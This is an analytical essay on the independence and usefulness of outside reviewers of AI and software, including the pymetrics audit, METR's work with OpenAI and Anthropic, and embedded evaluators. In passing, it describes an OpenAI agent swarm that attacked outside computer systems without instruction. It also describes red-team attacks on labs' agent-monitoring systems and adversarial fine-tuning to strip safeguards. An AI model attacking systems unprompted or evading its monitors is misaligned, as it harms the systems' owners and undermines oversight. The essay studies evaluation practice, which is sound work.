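NASA has run an independent software-checking programme in West Virginia since 1993, partly in response to recommendations made after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Its analysts don't answer to the managers of the missions whose software they check. They often start while the developers are still writing requirements, which shows that checkers can arrive early and stay independent. They protect their independence by reporting problems and leaving the developers to solve them. Co-design experts give up some of that protection when they propose solutions themselves.

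### The pymetrics audit

One well-documented attempt to combine closeness with independence involved pymetrics, a start-up that screened job applicants for employers. An employer's best staff in a given job played twelve short games based on psychological experiments, and a program learned how their play differed from other people's. Applicants then played the same games, and the program recommended those who played most like the employer's best staff.

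pymetrics promised that its models met the four-fifths rule, a guideline of US regulators. The rule compares the share of applicants who pass in different groups:

impact ratio = pass rate of the lowest-passing group / pass rate of the highest-passing group

The lower group's pass rate divided by the higher group's should be at least 0.8. If 50% of men pass, a model complies if 42% of women pass (a ratio of 0.84) but fails if only 35% do (0.7). pymetrics tested each model on past players who had stated their sex and ethnicity, typically more than 10,000 people, and said it never released a model that failed.

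In 2020 pymetrics invited computer scientists from Northeastern University in Boston to check this promise. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) calls the arrangement a cooperative audit, because the auditors were not employees but needed the company's help and consent.

pymetrics paid for the work. The auditors had asked other academics for advice on whether to accept money, and put several conditions on it. The payment was a grant to the university, so the auditors were not the company's contractors. According to the team's own report, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the money came in instalments, all of which arrived before pymetrics saw the findings. The company also supplied the computing power. Anyone can read the contract and the budget online.

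The contract, signed in March 2020, let the auditors publish unfavourable results, but they had to give pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem before discussing it publicly, a common practice among security researchers. The company could read drafts, but the auditors made the final decisions about the text. Source code, data and internal manuals stayed confidential. At pymetrics' request, the auditors also removed a section of their report that explained how the company trained its models, and they refer readers to a less detailed account in the paper.

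The two sides also agreed that the auditors would not question the choice of the four-fifths rule, the groups to which pymetrics applied it, or the decision to test for bias after training a model rather than before or during it. They would not examine combinations of groups, such as Black women. The auditors did not investigate whether the games measured anything useful for a job, which they said was beyond their competence as computer scientists.

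Within these limits, the auditors kept their methods secret. pymetrics knew which product they were auditing and that they might use fake data, but not what tests they would run. When the auditors needed more data or help with the code, they didn't explain why. They had eight of the digital notebooks in which pymetrics' data scientists built models. One was blank, and seven came from completed projects, including one with all its data.

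| Question | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use applicants' sex or ethnicity to score them? | No; the code used this information only to test for bias |
| Can an employer trick the system into releasing a biased model by supplying false data? | The auditors tried and failed. Either the code produced a model that passed or it could not produce one |
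| Could a careless or malicious employee release a biased model? | The software would not stop them, but a second data scientist had to review the work and a checklist of over 100 questions |
| Does the way pymetrics fills in missing data distort the test? | It affected groups differently, but made no substantive difference to the results |

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they described. The fourth result is perhaps the most useful to other companies, because it shows that the guarantee depended on people as well as code. The system did not repeat the bias test when someone uploaded a model, so two dishonest colleagues could have bypassed the test.

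### Objections to the audit

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of how to organise outside audits of AI, argues that pymetrics compromised the auditors' independence by helping to frame their questions. The auditors defended the limits by saying that US regulators had proposed the rule and defined the groups. They also publicly listed every restriction.

That defence is reasonable for a check on whether a company keeps a particular promise, but the promise was modest. Suppose equal numbers of four groups apply, and 50% of white men, 60% of white women, 60% of Black men and 40% of Black women pass. Then 55% of men and 50% of women pass, as do 55% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. Both ratios are about 0.91, well above the four-fifths rule's limit of 0.8. But the pass rate for Black women is only 0.67 times that of the highest-passing groups, which the agreed questions could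 not have revealed. A lottery would also usually satisfy the rule because it treats every group alike, but it would be useless for finding good employees.

By IEEE 1012's definitions, the auditors had good technical independence but only partial managerial independence. They chose the tests, but the company helped decide what the tests were about.

Another objection is that paid auditors may not be objective. Wilson and colleagues accept that this doubt is legitimate. But they argue that if only free audits count as objective, only people who can afford to work for nothing will do them, and graduate students will do much of the work without pay. Without money from a neutral source, such as a government or foundation grant, many academics and journalists might not be able to support themselves during an audit. The auditors' conditions prevented pymetrics from withholding payment after a bad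 result, but the auditors could still hope to be hired again by pymetrics or by another company that had read the report.

Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. According to a footnote, these employees contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. The original plan was a report that pymetrics could give to its clients, and the two sides agreed to write the paper together only after the audit was over. A paper by the auditors alone would have been easier to trust, although they also published their own report.

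The auditors also had to take pymetrics's word that it had picked five of the completed notebooks at random from the previous six months. They watched a data scientist build and release a model to confirm that the process matched the notebooks.

The cooperative format can also be much weaker than this. *Outsider Oversight* describes an audit that HireVue, another hiring-software firm, commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA. HireVue controlled the scope, and public statements about the results went through its own public relations channels. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the pymetrics case as an example of accountability done well. The pymetrics audit was good compared with HireVue's, but it covered only five narrow questions about the code from one summer.

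Later researchers asked for data instead. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) draws on pymetrics records from December 2018 to December 2022, including records of real applicants. Its researchers signed non-disclosure agreements about company information but kept full control of the design, analysis and interpretation. This removed the company's influence over the questions, the main weakness of the 2020 audit.

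### What METR admits about itself

METR says it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, so it avoids the kind of payment that worried the Northeastern team. It also says that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and charge for model use. pymetrics supplied computing power only for its own audit, whereas METR also uses its free tokens for research and engineering. A company that ended the relationship could therefore disrupt work unrelated to evaluating that company.

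METR has also acknowledged, in a statement that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided information for METR's 2026 Frontier Risk Report. In the report, METR acknowledges that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the terms of the project and smaller decisions.

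One of those terms let any company withdraw, for any reason, before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce the withdrawal. So readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started the process and left when the results looked bad. If the companies with the most to hide are the most likely to leave, a report on those that stay will make the industry look safer than it is.

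METR also set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims of little relevance is normal editing, but METR says the need for good relations played a part. An evaluator without that need might have investigated some of those claims until it could defend them. Comparisons would also have been useful to the public, since a company that looks worse than its rivals has a reason to improve.

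METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. This matters for other evaluators because METR had refused payment, which removed the most obvious conflict of interest, and it still needed something only the companies could give.

### The case that embedding is no real check

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and named METR as an example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

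*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and that it has no authority Anthropic could not take away. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would usually have to step aside. Gyges thinks many METR employees would fail a similar test, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the result.

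Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands of employees. This is a good argument against relying on METR to notice everything that happens in the company, but a weaker one against a study of a single question. Two and a half full-time staff were enough for METR's work on how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

The argument about funding is more complicated. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of nonprofit work on AI and gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR split off. It also funded a programme at RAND, a research institute, that provided $10 million of METR's recent income. Gyges suspects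 there was an understanding that the money would reach METR but admits to having no proof.

Without proof, the RAND grant shows little about anyone's intentions. But when funders, evaluators and developers in a small field know each other well, there will be familiarity threats even if every grant is proper. A funder's wealth may also rise with the value of the company its grantee evaluates.

METR's later work is some evidence that these ties do not prevent criticism. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic had publicly understated how much its research had accelerated, and said the company might already have crossed its own warning threshold. Jurkovic and colleagues also report that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed their text for publication. A company about to sell shares would not have wanted METR's conclusions, though outsiders cannot know what METR would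 have written without the ties.

The lack of legal authority may be the strongest objection, although Gyges lists it last and suggests it matters least. METR's people know that Anthropic can ask them to leave, and better staff or funding with fewer conflicts of interest would not change that.

### Reasons to embed anyway

Without evaluators inside the company, the public depends entirely on the company's own account. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes an essay in which Amodei concedes that, although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

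Some dangers also arise before there is a finished product to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the example of a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems, including those of the company Hugging Face, without being told to. The behaviour arose early in development, so a test shortly before release could not have caught it. An outside evaluator also needs to know how the company supervises its models and what its staff do when they see something worrying. Apollo Research hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but that does not weaken the point about timing.

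An evaluator who works without the developer loses access to some information. Twelve of the 15 reports on METR's list of model evaluations describe work in partnership with a developer. The other three, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, involved no company. METR had complete freedom over what to write in those three, but for its Frontier Risk Report it needed facts about how companies use and monitor AI internally, which it could not have learned by testing from outside. METR considers that report an improvement on its earlier work, but wants clearer standards next time for what companies must disclose.

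Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on what a company decides to build.

### Are embedded evaluators like bank supervisors?

Amodei's comparison is accurate about where the evaluators work, since large American banks have government examiners on their premises for long periods. But the examiners' legal position is very different from the evaluators'.

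| | Federal bank examiner in the US | METR team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Right to be there | Comes from the law; the bank cannot refuse | Comes from Anthropic's consent |
| Access | All the bank's affairs, with power to question officers under oath | What Anthropic agrees to share |
| Power to act | The examiner's agency can forbid unsafe practices, impose fines and remove managers | None; METR can advise and publish |
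| Money | A public agency pays, in some cases from fees that banks must pay by law | METR takes no fee but uses free access and tokens |
| Publication | Examination reports are mostly confidential | METR publishes, subject to Anthropic's redactions |

Bank examiners refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, and courts decide the punishment, so Gyges overstates regulators' powers in writing that they will send employees to prison for wrongdoing. But a banker who lies to an examiner does risk prison, and it is a crime for examiners to accept gifts from a bank they examine. An embedded evaluator at an AI company has mainly a contract and a reputation to rely on.

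METR does better in the last row because it can tell the public a good deal. But it cannot force a change, which bank examiners can do without telling the public why. An embedded evaluator is therefore more like an unusually well-informed critic than a supervisor. Publicity does put some pressure on Anthropic, because ending a commitment it has announced would attract attention that the silent exit from METR's earlier pilot would not have.

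Legal power does not guarantee good supervision either. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not appreciated how serious they were or acted forcefully enough. Examiners can also grow too close to the people they work with.

Amodei did not claim that METR already had a supervisor's powers, and he asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes them among five principles for a future law. Until such a law exists, the comparison to a supervisor describes what embedded evaluators could become.

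### Ways to protect independence

Z-Inspection relies on volunteers, who don't have to fear losing a paying customer. But volunteers can still become attached to a design they helped shape, and they may want to stay on good terms with the hospital or university that lets them study its system. As the pymetrics auditors argued, a field that depends on unpaid work also excludes many capable people.

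Using different people at different stages keeps experts from reviewing their own work. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. After Enron's collapse, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other work that auditors may do for their clients. As *Outsider Oversight* notes, the act also created a public board to oversee auditors and required firms to periodically change the partner in charge of an audit.

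At the invented hospital, this would mean that a second panel carries out the one-year review. The first panel could hand over its log and answer questions, but would not write the verdict. The same division may soon be necessary at frontier companies. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks in 2026 attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found new weaknesses. If OpenAI repairs the system on their advice, someone else should judge the repair. A second team costs more and needs time to learn the system, and there may not be enough experts for two. NASA takes a cheaper precaution, in which the outsiders report the fault and the engineers devise the remedy.

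Public or pooled funding would deal with the problem of who pays. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the money for evaluation should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither existed yet. Anthropic also says an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet in September 2026 it announced that it would fund evaluation by Accenture, a consulting firm that is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

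Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, so it may not be financially dependent in the ordinary sense. American audit rules would probably still prohibit the arrangement. They let auditors buy a client's products in the normal course of business but not enter a direct business partnership with the client, and a joint investment on this scale looks much more like a partnership. A compulsory levy on AI companies, paid to a body that chose the evaluators, would keep the industry funding evaluations without letting each company choose its own evaluator.

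Experts need a law to give them a right of entry, because funding reform does not provide one. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, but a pledge is easier to abandon than a legal duty. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that the company calling for restraint is currently winning the race. Fortune (2026) describes a proposed American law, the FRONTIER Act, under which outside experts would evaluate whether companies' safety measures keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. According to the article, this would likely create a market for independent verification, much as earlier technologies came to support inspectors and insurers.

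A market for audits can weaken independence if companies choose their own auditors. *Outsider Oversight* cites strong evidence that audits get worse when the audited party selects and pays the auditor. It criticises a New York City proposal that required an "independent auditor" for hiring software without explaining who would select or vet one. A useful law would have to specify who does this, what the auditor may see, and what happens when a company refuses. It would also need a standard to audit against, and Cotra worries that talk of auditing is ahead of the science.

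Companies can employ several evaluators without waiting for a law to require it. Anthropic is working with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. If at least two evaluators examine the same question, their results are more likely to reveal an error or lenient judgement by one of them. If one studies biological weapons and another studies sabotage, the company still has only one opinion on each danger. The company can also keep only the evaluators it finds easiest to work with, unless someone else decides which ones to rehire.

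## Do engineers act on the advice, and are the systems better for it?

Even with excellent access, an independent expert achieves nothing if the engineers ignore the advice, and advice they follow may still not help anyone. Suppose the engineers at the invented hospital agree that their triage model should be allowed to raise a patient's urgency but never lower it. They have accepted the advice, but the system changes only when they write the rule into the software. Patients benefit only if the seriously ill then reach a doctor sooner, which may not happen at night, when the only doctor may be busy.

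Each step from advice to a better system needs different evidence. The minutes of a meeting can show that the engineers agreed with the advice, and comparing two versions of the software can show that they changed it, but it takes a study of patients to show whether the change helped. Experts can also easily get too much credit for a change that the engineers had already planned.

### Getting owners to act

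Owners are free to ignore a Z-Inspection team's recommendations. The method's users say that getting owners to act on at least some of them is one of their main challenges and an open area of research.

DFKI redefined the main aim of its skin-lesion tool after the workshops. The Seoul team reported no change to its diabetes tool, but it published before the engineers had much time to make any. Outsiders would learn far more from a list of recommendations with the owner's response to each a year later than from a report published soon after the workshops.

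Low uptake can be due to the advice rather than to stubborn owners. Experts can be wrong, or ask for something that isn't worth doing. They can also disagree, as they did about early detection of melanoma, where no design could have satisfied everyone.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

In 2025, OpenAI and METR published something close to such a list for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make it work. OpenAI cannot recall such a model, and users can train it further to remove its safeguards. Before the release, OpenAI therefore trained versions of it as a skilled attacker might, to comply with dangerous requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. It then tested whether these versions reached "High", the danger threshold in its safety rules.

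OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review this method. The reviewers received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, details of the training data, and results from an earlier model, o4-mini, and had an hour to question the OpenAI team. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b after receiving their advice, so the reviewers could still influence the method.

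METR's recommendations to OpenAI had to concern catastrophic risk and improve the way OpenAI drew out or tested dangerous abilities (METR, 2025). OpenAI also had to be able to carry them out within 14 working days, using data it could obtain. METR's review did not cover whether to release the model. These limits probably raised the share of recommendations that OpenAI adopted, because they excluded the most demanding and unwelcome advice in advance.

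METR made 17 recommendations and later judged how many OpenAI had implemented.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to draw out dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Further information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI implemented five of the six recommendations that METR had marked as urgent, but only three of the other 11. Across all the reviewers, OpenAI reports that it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 urgent ones but only two of the ten less urgent ones. It had so little time that it made sense to deal with the urgent ones first.

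Some of the advice clearly changed the tests. In one of them, ProtocolQA, a model has to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's earlier model o3 had not beaten experts, so it could decide whether a model counted as High. METR wanted OpenAI to train the attacker's version on material more like the test, since an attacker could do the same. OpenAI added procedures with deliberate errors to the training data.

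OpenAI also built a new test with three questions about each of 52 unpublished procedures. A model may have read published procedures during training, so unpublished ones are a better test of whether it can find a mistake by itself. Twelve scientists with doctorates took the test for comparison. OpenAI set the warning level at 36.4%, a score that four-fifths of the scientists did not exceed, and every model scored lower.

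### What OpenAI declined

OpenAI explained why it declined three urgent recommendations. One was to let the model make several attempts in every test and keep the best. OpenAI had done this in some tests and expected little gain from rerunning the others this way. Another was to stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model was High, because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that ProtocolQA measured something no other test did.

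The third recommendation was to measure how much an open model would add for someone whose closed model refuses to help. OpenAI replied that its closed models already answered nearly all the harmless questions used in place of dangerous ones, so it would learn little about real attacks from the comparison.

These reasons are plausible, and the second shows why adopting every recommendation would be a poor goal. METR wanted OpenAI to make its ProtocolQA results more reliable, but the declined recommendation would have removed the test from the decision, so OpenAI could hardly have done both.

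OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight. The difference probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI lists this as done, but METR considers it only partly done because OpenAI described its decision as a "holistic process" without saying what results would be enough. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them.

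The totals don't fit together either. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five. But if 12 recommendations were urgent and METR marked six of those, the others must have made at least six. OpenAI may have merged or split some recommendations in its count. The discrepancy is minor, but it is a reason not to read much into a figure such as "50% adopted" without the list of recommendations.

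METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account. METR did not change its conclusions, but it removed a comparison between OpenAI's early draft and the published paper because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. The comparison was relevant to how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear criteria. Confidentiality can therefore hide the evidence outsiders most need to know what advice achieved.

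OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High. The reviewers gave people better grounds to believe this, but OpenAI would have had to test the model with the original method as well to find out whether that would have changed the answer.

### A disagreement about a threshold

A company can also accept many corrections without answering the main criticism. In May 2026, METR expected Anthropic to make corrections to its report on automated research, but these did not resolve METR's main complaint, that the evidence was weak. METR (2026) said it would review the report again if other changes affected its opinion.

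The dispute over Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, was about whether the company had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes that threshold as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In August, Anthropic put its own speedup below that level. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's clearest tests no longer registered improvements, because its models already scored near the top.

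METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, although it agreed that the risk was low. These findings are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra went further and said that, after reading her METR colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

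More data of the same kind might not have settled the question, because both organisations' estimates were close to two and very uncertain. When the evidence is too weak to tell 1.9 from 2.1, the result depends on who decides and what they do when they are unsure.

Anthropic makes the decision and also writes the threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a revised version. The company changed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons at the same time. According to The Next Web, the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" people who want such weapons, while the new wording covers AI that can replace scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may help significantly but do not meet the new threshold, so they might well have met the old one.

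Companies can have good reasons to revise a threshold, for example if the first version was too vague to test. But METR can only argue about whether Anthropic has reached a threshold, and cannot stop the company from changing it. Even an outside audit requested by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would have produced only advice.

Anthropic changed its position in November. Zinner reports that the company wrote in an early amendment to its share sale prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, its description of its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, said the model had probably not met it. The next day, in a second amendment, the company said it had determined that it had met the threshold, because of the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because the first concerns a single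 model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

The determination came five days after METR published its review. METR may have influenced it, but the timing doesn't prove this, and Anthropic gave a different reason from METR's. Anthropic did not concede that the July models had crossed the threshold, so that part of the disagreement is unresolved.

### Evidence that the advice helps

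Most of the evidence on effects comes from case reports by participants. The Z-Inspection experts usually wrote theirs together with the owners of the system. METR described its own influence on OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI described how well it had responded to advice. Participants can explain how a question led to a decision, which an outsider might never discover, but they also have a reason to think their work was worthwhile.

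None of these reports compares the project with a similar one that had no outside experts. Engineers improve prototypes anyway, so a better second version is weak evidence that the experts caused the improvement. Successful cases are probably also more likely to reach the public. A company that ignored or disliked its reviewers has little reason to help them publish, and some contracts allow it to refuse.

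The randomised trial in Copenhagen is much stronger evidence, but it tested the alerts, not the panel's advice, which came later. No later trial has compared the emergency service before and after it followed the recommendations.

### Tests of an assurance framework

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried to test a method of outside review directly. They use "assurance" to mean a review of a system's development as well as its performance, which can start before the system exists. Reviewers interview everyone from managers to the people the system affects. They then rate each stage of the work on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and use the criteria for the next level up as recommendations.

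The researchers applied this to two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a tool for labelling business documents at a private firm, which had already abandoned it. They interviewed four employees. A manager said the firm had wanted to show it was doing something with AI, and the designer said they had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The other was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed seven people, including three future users. One of these users wanted to know how the tool would affect people who need housing, but had no way to find out.

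The first finding supports asking about a system's purpose early. Kim and colleagues argue that an early review would have reduced the losses from the failure. That is likely, but it assumes that managers who were determined to have an AI project would have listened.

The researchers also developed their rating scale partly from the interviews about the document tool, then tried the scale on the same tool, so a good fit was to be expected. The housing tool was a fairer test. They did not collect performance data on either system, although judging results is half of the method's purpose, and they did not interview anyone in need of housing.

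The researchers then gave a ten-minute presentation of the method to six specialists in AI auditing and governance, whom they had found through their own contacts, and asked for their opinions. None of the six had used the method, but most thought it sound and expected it to be useful. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked for agreeing to an outside review, since internal teams know the business better. The accounting firm PwC helped fund the work, and accounting firms could sell this kind of review, so an independent group should repeat the tests.

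Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call their evidence exploratory. They did quite well by the standards of the field, since earlier research they cite found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

### Humanities scholars in the laboratory

An older project in other sciences was better designed for comparison. Erik Fisher, a science policy researcher at Arizona State University, started Socio-Technical Integration Research in 2009 with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Doctoral students from the social sciences and humanities each spent about 12 weeks in each of two laboratories, usually in different countries. The plan was for ten students to visit 20 laboratories in North America, Europe and Asia.

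The visitors met regularly with researchers and asked them about a decision they were currently making: what the opportunity or problem was, what they needed to consider, what else they could do, and what might follow. The visitors did not bring a list of ethical demands. Fisher's idea was that researchers make many small choices with social consequences, and that these are easier to change during the work than after it is finished.

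Fisher and his colleagues reported that researchers became more aware of the social side of their work. Some also changed their practices, for example by working more safely or trying new experimental ideas. The visitors asked the same questions in every laboratory, so they could compare how laboratories with different customs and pressures responded.

This is better evidence than a single case because similar effects appeared in many places, but it still leaves a lot of doubt. The laboratories were willing to take part, nobody assigned them at random, and the scholars who asked the questions also recorded the effects. Comparing two laboratories that both had visitors reveals little about how either would have developed without one. The results also concern researchers' thinking and daily practice, so they cannot show whether the technology later did more good or less harm. The project supports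 the claim that regular conversations with an outsider can change technical work, which is an important part of the case for co-design.

### What a review costs

Few reviews report how many hours they took, but METR's assessment of Anthropic's rate of progress is an exception. The staffing figures that Bot Mutiny reports add up to about 28 weeks of work for one person on that single question. Anthropic's staff also had to prepare data, give interviews and check the text for secrets.

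Z-Inspection looks cheaper than it is because it relies on volunteers. Attendance at the Copenhagen panel's four workshops totaled 83. Assuming each workshop lasted two hours, participants spent a combined 166 hours in meetings, not counting time spent writing or reading reports. The experts' employers paid for those hours, or the experts gave up their own free time.

The interviews for the assurance framework lasted one to two hours each, so the housing agency spent 7 to 14 hours of staff time on them, which is little for a large organisation. Answering follow-up questions and changing the system would take much more.

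Evaluators also need money between reviews. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, for research as well as risk assessments. Evaluators need good security too, because holding several companies' secrets makes them an attractive target. In two incidents that METR reported in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

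The effect of delay is harder to estimate, because nobody knows beforehand whether a tool works or does harm. Each month that a review holds the tool back, patients lose its benefits if it works and are protected if it does harm. OpenAI's limit of 14 working days kept the delay short but excluded advice that would take longer. A slow review can also go out of date. METR's opinion of the models that Anthropic had on 15 July appeared 16 weeks later, on 5 November, and Anthropic's description of Claude Mythos 5.2 followed within four days.

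A review can also mislead people when a company uses it as publicity. OpenAI wrote that it had engaged outside experts to "independently review and validate" its method. A hurried reader could easily take this to mean that METR had approved the release of gpt-oss, a question METR did not examine. Kim and colleagues warn that organisations may use reviews like theirs for show, and suggest that publishing the results regularly could press organisations to improve. Publication would help most if it included the advice the company declined, because otherwise a company can pay for a review, adopt only the easy recommendations and advertise that it did so.

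### A study that could settle the question

Kim and colleagues say a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study lasting several years, in which reviewers find problems, help the organisation fix them and return to check whether the system has improved. Medical AI would be a good place to start, because many hospitals build similar tools and already record what happens to their patients.

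Suppose researchers recruit hospital projects that have a prototype but have not settled its purpose, and randomly assign each project to one of three groups. The first group develops its tools as usual. The second also works with a panel of outside experts. The third gets the same number of extra hours for its own staff to question and test the design. Without the third group, the panel could look useful only because the projects got more time.

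Before projects are assigned to groups, every team writes down the changes it already plans, so that nobody later credits the panel with them. Assessors who don't know each project's group then compare its early and late versions.

| Question | What the study would measure |
|---|---|
| Did the engineers take the advice? | The share of recommendations they adopted, partly adopted or declined, with reasons, after 6 and 18 months |
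| Did the system change? | Differences between versions that were not in the original plan |
| Did the change help? | Patients' results compared with usual care, including missed cases, false alarms and differences between groups of patients |
| Was it worth the cost? | Hours spent by experts and engineers, and weeks of delay |

Researchers would have to count the projects that hospitals abandon. A panel does something valuable when it persuades a hospital to drop a useless tool, but a study of only finished tools would miss this.

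The main difficulty is size. Suppose 20% of ordinary projects produce a tool that helps patients more than usual care does, and outside experts could raise this to 40%. The number of projects needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 79

Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and using 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Three groups would require 237 projects. If each panel had 15 experts who worked 40 hours each, the panels alone would take 47,400 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work for one person. A smaller effect would require a larger study.

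A cheaper first step would be to plant known faults, such as a gap in the data for older patients, in a few prototypes and count how many the outside panel and the in-house team each find. This would show whether the outsiders find more faults, but not whether anyone acts on their findings.

Frontier AI needs different measures, since there are too few companies to divide into comparison groups and catastrophes are too rare to count. Security work is the easiest part to test. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. After the company fixes them, a second team could attack the old and new versions without knowing which is which. If fewer attacks succeed against the new version, the advice has made the system safer in at least that respect.

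Forecasts could test the value of outside judgement on questions like the research threshold. METR and Anthropic could each state the probability that a given measure of progress will exceed a fixed level in six months. Each forecast's error is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If METR said 70%, Anthropic said 30% and the event happened, METR's error would be 0.09 and Anthropic's 0.49. One good forecast could be luck, but several dozen would begin to show whether the outsiders knew something that the company did not know or would not admit. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on the definition of the event and let a third party decide whether it had happened.
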